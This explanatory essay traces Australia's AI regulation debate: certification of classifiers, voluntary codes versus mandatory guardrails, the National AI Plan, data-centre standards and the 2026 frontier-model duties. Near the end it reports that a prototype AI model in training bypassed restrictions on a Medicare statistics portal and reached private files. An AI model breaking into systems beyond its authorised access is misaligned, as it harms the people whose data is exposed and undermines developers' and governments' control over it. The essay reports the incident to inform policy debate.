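For a small image classifier, a certificate could be stronger evidence under guardrail 4 than an ordinary test, because it covers every change to an image up to a set limit, while a test covers only the changes someone tried. The records would need to include that limit, the model version and how the computer rounds numbers. Murray's altered network was almost as accurate as the original and received nearly as many certificates from the 2025 program, so a customer who saw only those figures would have had no reason to suspect it.

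A certified answer can also be wrong. On the animal and vehicle images, the 2025 program certified 46% of the network's answers, but only 36% of all answers were both certified and correct. About one image in ten therefore had a wrong answer with a valid certificate. Similarly, a hiring program could pass a robustness check while ranking every woman below every man. To prove it was fair, someone would first have to define fairness mathematically, and people would disagree about the definition.

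Proof is harder still for a general-purpose language model. A question may have many acceptable answers, and adding just the word "not" to it may rightly change the answer. Size may be less of an obstacle, since Murray cites work that extends this type of certification to models with a billion parameters. The main difficulty is stating what to prove about a model that people use for purposes nobody planned.

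Proof can still limit what such a model can do to other systems. The seL4 kernel's proven protection against unauthorised changes to data doesn't depend on how a program works. If the software firm ran its hiring model on a system like this, it could prevent the model from changing payroll records even if nobody understood the model. The firm would still have to set the permissions correctly. Murray wanted a similar separation between Falcon and Windows, which would contain a failure without anyone having to predict it. But separation wouldn't prevent a biased ranking, because the firm has authorised the model to rank applicants.

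## How the debate moved from mandatory rules to existing law

Methods like Murray's can show that a system meets a requirement, but someone has to impose the requirement first. Since 2023 Australians have debated whether the law should impose such requirements on AI, and whether AI needs its own law. The government favoured binding rules for high-risk AI in 2024 but dropped them in 2025. In November 2026 it announced binding duties only for companies that build the most advanced models.

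### Voluntary codes and their record

The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, the country's largest business association, argued for voluntary rules in its *Response to the ‘Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Australia’* (2023). It said that privacy, consumer, competition, copyright and discrimination law already covered many of the risks, so a separate AI law would probably duplicate them. Its members had reported no specific problems with existing rules beyond those the government was already reviewing or had recently reviewed. The chamber opposed certification and new AI laws for the time being, but was open to guardrails where consultation with industry showed a need. It wanted existing regulators to assess AI in their own sectors.

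The lack of complaints from the chamber's members is weak evidence that the law was adequate. The members are businesses, which notice costly or unclear rules, and don't include job applicants rejected by a biased program.

In its *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023), Reset.Tech Australia, a group concerned with digital threats to democracy, rejected both voluntary rules and co-regulation, in which an industry drafts its own code and a regulator approves it. It cited how both approaches had worked for social media. Only eight companies had signed Australia's voluntary code on disinformation, and Telegram was not among them. The eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety, had sent back the industry's draft safety codes because they did not protect users enough. After the industry resubmitted them, the commissioner accepted six and permanently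 rejected two.

These cases count more against voluntary rules than against co-regulation. Telegram could ignore the disinformation code, but the commissioner could refuse a weak safety code and write a stronger one, even if users had to wait for it. An AI company that cuts corners would have the same reason as Telegram to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

In 2023, the Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, took a position between these two. It thought a voluntary code would not be enough, but it also opposed a comprehensive AI Act. It wanted the government to extend existing laws and add targeted new ones where necessary.

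### Acting early or waiting for a gap

By September 2024 the government was proposing binding rules, and many of the academics in the Scimex collection were pleased. Lisa Given, an information scientist at RMIT University, welcomed the Voluntary Standard as an interim measure but thought that consumers and employees needed mandatory guardrails too. Given cited an ABC survey of business leaders, which found that a third of businesses using AI hadn't told employees or customers. Telling people is one of the easier things a business can do, and Australia had had voluntary ethics principles for AI since 2019. The figure therefore gives some support to the view that advice alone doesn't change habits, although many of those businesses may never have heard of the principles.

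The Australian Academy of Science called for the "urgent introduction" of the guardrails. It wanted "anticipatory regulation" to prepare the country for coming changes.

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, had recommended nearly the opposite in January. Its *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024) proposed that governments look at how people use AI, or are about to, and ask whether that use makes serious harm more likely than it would be without AI. A self-driving car, for example, should be compared with a licensed human driver, not with a world free of accidents. If the risk was higher, governments should find out who could control it and whether existing law already dealt with it. If the law did not, they should consider amending it first, and introduce new regulation only as a last resort and only if its benefits exceeded its costs.

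One of the commission's examples came from Europe, where officials had warned that AI could generate inaudible sounds to keep truck drivers at the wheel for too long. Australia already limits how long truck drivers may drive, so a trucking company that did this would break the law whatever technology it used. The example is weaker evidence that existing law covers whoever designed and sold the device because, as the department had warned, many existing laws don't cover developers.

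The commission also advised patience with general-purpose models, because nobody could yet know most of their uses. Waiting makes sense for harms that a court can later remedy, but it is riskier for the dangers that worried Michael Noetel. He told Scimex that researchers and the public both feared losing control of future AI systems or people using them for biological attacks. The commission had explicitly left artificial general intelligence out of its paper, so it hadn't weighed the risk of waiting in those cases.

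The Center for Data Innovation, part of the American think tank ITIF, also objected. Its *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* asked for goals in each sector and used the Robodebt scandal to argue against rules specific to AI. Robodebt was an automated scheme that the Australian government introduced in 2016 to recover welfare payments. It sent out more than 700,000 debt notices, 470,000 of them wrong. The center blamed bad policy and a lack of supervision, and thought that rules aimed at AI would distract from such failures.

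Robodebt is a good argument against tying the rules to AI, because the scheme matched records and averaged people's incomes, which is simple arithmetic, and an AI law might not have covered it. But it gives little support for relying on existing law. The scheme was already unlawful, yet the government did not agree to repay the money until 2020. The center's remedy, human oversight with clear lines of accountability, is also close to what guardrails 1 and 5 would require.

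The two sides also disagreed about public trust. Nicole Gillespie, who studies trust in organisations at the University of Queensland, reported a 2023 survey in which 70% of Australians thought AI regulation was necessary and only a third thought existing laws and safeguards were sufficient. Three in four said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if the organisation using it had ways to assure them of its reliability. The Center for Data Innovation argued instead that once basic rules exist, people come to trust a technology by using it, and further rules add little, citing an earlier ITIF study of privacy law and internet use. Neither piece of evidence is conclusive, since people may not act as they say they will in a survey, and internet privacy rules are only loosely comparable to rules for a hiring program.

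Dickinson (2024) reported in *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* that a Senate committee called for dedicated legislation on high-risk AI across the whole economy in November 2024, with a list of high-risk uses that would include general-purpose models. The list would have removed some of the uncertainty that the actuaries had complained about. Two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, agreed in their *Dissenting report* that AI was one of the century's greatest policy challenges but wanted protections that didn't infringe on the opportunities it offered.

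### The turn to existing law

In August 2025, the government was still preparing to regulate high-risk AI, possibly through an AI Act. That month, the Productivity Commission urged it to pause work on the mandatory guardrails and use AI-specific rules only as a last resort, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. The commission estimated that AI could add $116 billion to the economy over the next decade and raise labour productivity by 4.3%.

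That estimate covers the gains from AI as a whole. It doesn't show how much of the gain the guardrails would have cost.

The commission proposed resuming work only after the government had finished reviewing existing laws for gaps. *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia*, an article in the policy magazine The Policymaker, accepted that such reviews were important but argued that people could suffer significant harm in the meantime. This is a fair objection to a review without a deadline, but it would be weaker if the government reviewed the riskiest fields first and changed each law as it found a gap.

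In October 2025 the government published new voluntary guidance on adopting AI, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources described as an updated and simplified successor to the Voluntary Standard. The government announced an AI Safety Institute in November, and on 2 December it released the National AI Plan, which left out the mandatory guardrails.

The plan had three aims: to capture the economic opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. For safety, it relied mainly on existing laws, which regulators would apply to AI while the government looked for harms those laws failed to cover. In a July 2026 speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that trying to legislate for every possible risk could mean Australia missed out on investment altogether. He also wanted the flexibility to learn from other countries and to deal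 with problems as they arose.

Javaan Chahl, an engineer at the University of South Australia, defended the plan in Scimex's second collection of comments. Chahl thought it almost impossible to define AI precisely enough for a court without also catching ordinary software. The actuaries' sales forecasting model, for example, fitted the government's definition of a general-purpose model. Legislators can avoid some of this problem by regulating a decision, such as whom to interview, regardless of how the employer makes it, much as anti-discrimination law already does.

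Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, also supported the plan. Selvadurai thought that building on existing law would prevent the gaps and overlaps that often come with new technology laws, and that AI's uses were too varied for one general law.

Timothy Koskie, a researcher at the University of Sydney, doubted that existing laws were enough to regulate AI. Koskie argued that they had already failed to protect Australian news publishers when overseas platforms took much of their revenue, and that the government was now stretching them further. The example shows that a law can remain in force for years while the business it was written for changes. But it concerns competition and market power more than safety, so it doesn't show that discrimination or consumer law would fail in the same way.

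Joseph Davis, a computer scientist at the same university, thought the treatment of risk was the weakest part of the plan. He welcomed the AI Safety Institute but objected that any new regulation had to be "technology-neutral" and fit within existing legal frameworks. Dali Kaafar, who runs Macquarie University's Cyber Security Hub, wanted the institute to test how systems fail and how to protect them from misuse. An institute can do much of this with publicly available models, but to examine an unreleased model it needs the developer's consent or a law that compels access.

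Later that month the Productivity Commission published its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*. The Commission again called for technology-specific regulation only as a last resort, and noted that the government had now committed to using existing laws.

The Australian Government did not reply to the Senate committee's call for an AI law until 1 April 2026. Its response compared AI with electricity and the internet, as a technology that could reshape the whole economy (Australian Government, 2026). The comparison doesn't favour either side of the debate, because electricity is subject to both general laws on fraud and negligence and specific rules for wiring and appliances.

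### Mandatory standards for data centres

Albanese used the word "mandatory" again in July 2026, but with a different meaning. In a speech, he announced a set of Australian Standards for AI, which the government hoped to bring to Parliament early in 2027. In the accompanying release, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton said large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay their full connection costs and use water efficiently. AI companies would not be allowed to train models on Australian creative work without the artist's control. A new Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department would coordinate the work.

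None of this restored the ten guardrails. A rule about a data centre's electricity supply, for example, would not stop the retailer's hiring program from ranking women below men.

Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) called the speech a significant shift away from voluntary instruments, while Maddocks' *Commonwealth Government announces Australian Standards for AI* (2026) presented it as building on the National AI Plan. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the government was adding binding rules for building and training AI while leaving its use to existing law. Stephen King of the Productivity Commission welcomed this split in *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions* (2026). He supported national rules for data centres but called it naïve to try to cover all of AI's harms and benefits in a single set of laws.

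Existing law was also changing. On 20 July the government set out its priorities for consumer safety, which included privacy reform and a "digital duty of care". According to Gadens' *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities*, this duty would require companies to assess risks and reduce them before anyone was harmed, whereas the Online Safety Act relies on complaints from users. Prevention was a main purpose of the guardrails, so part of their approach may return through online safety law.

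A month later both houses of Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. In *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) said the committee was the Coalition's idea. Both major parties therefore wanted Parliament to examine AI, though supporting the committee didn't commit either of them to an AI Act.

### The Medicare breach and the new regulator

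In September 2026 OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its models, a prototype still in training, had broken into a government website three months earlier. The model had bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and reached a section that held private files. OpenAI sent the warning to a general email inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

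Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One was to consider requiring AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Another was to consider criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply.

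On 10 November Albanese announced legislation for all companies operating in Australia that develop frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. They would have to let independent evaluators examine their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and use, and notify the government quickly of incidents. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. White adds in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that developers would have to assess risks and keep disclosing how they manage safety and security.

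Several of these duties resemble the 2024 guardrails on risk management, testing and conformity assessment. The reporting duty goes further than guardrail 8 because it brings in the government. But a report to the government wouldn't give other possible victims the technical traces that Murray had wanted from Anthropic a year earlier unless the government passed them on.

The new duties are also much narrower. In the hiring example, they would apply to the overseas company if its model counted as a frontier model, but not to the software firm or the retailer. Noetel and Good Ancestors argued in 2024 for concentrating on the leading developers, and the government has now moved in that direction. Biased hiring, one of the main examples in the proposals paper, is still left to existing law.

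The breach also made a stronger case for AI-specific rules than much of the earlier argument. The Productivity Commission had asked for evidence of a real harm, someone able to control it and a gap in the law. A model had entered a government system, its developer was in the best position to prevent this, and the review's recommendation suggests that no clear duty to report existed. The commission's method has a drawback, because the evidence came from a breach that the government learned of three months late.

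Enforcement may be easier than it looked in 2024. Albanese had argued in July that AI companies need Australian land and energy, which gives the country some power to set terms. OpenAI is helping to build a large data centre outside Sydney. Enforcement would be harder against a developer with no staff or buildings in Australia.

By early December 2026 the frontier duties were still a plan. In *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, Neely (2026) describes a series of separate measures, each with its own timetable. A smaller change takes effect sooner. From 10 December, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies if a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty applies even if a person reviews the result.

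The retailer would probably have to disclose its hiring program under this rule, even though a manager chooses whom to interview. Guardrail 6 would have required the retailer to tell applicants that AI was involved. A line in a privacy policy is easier to miss, and an applicant who finds it will learn that a program helped make the decision, but not whether anyone has tested the program for bias.
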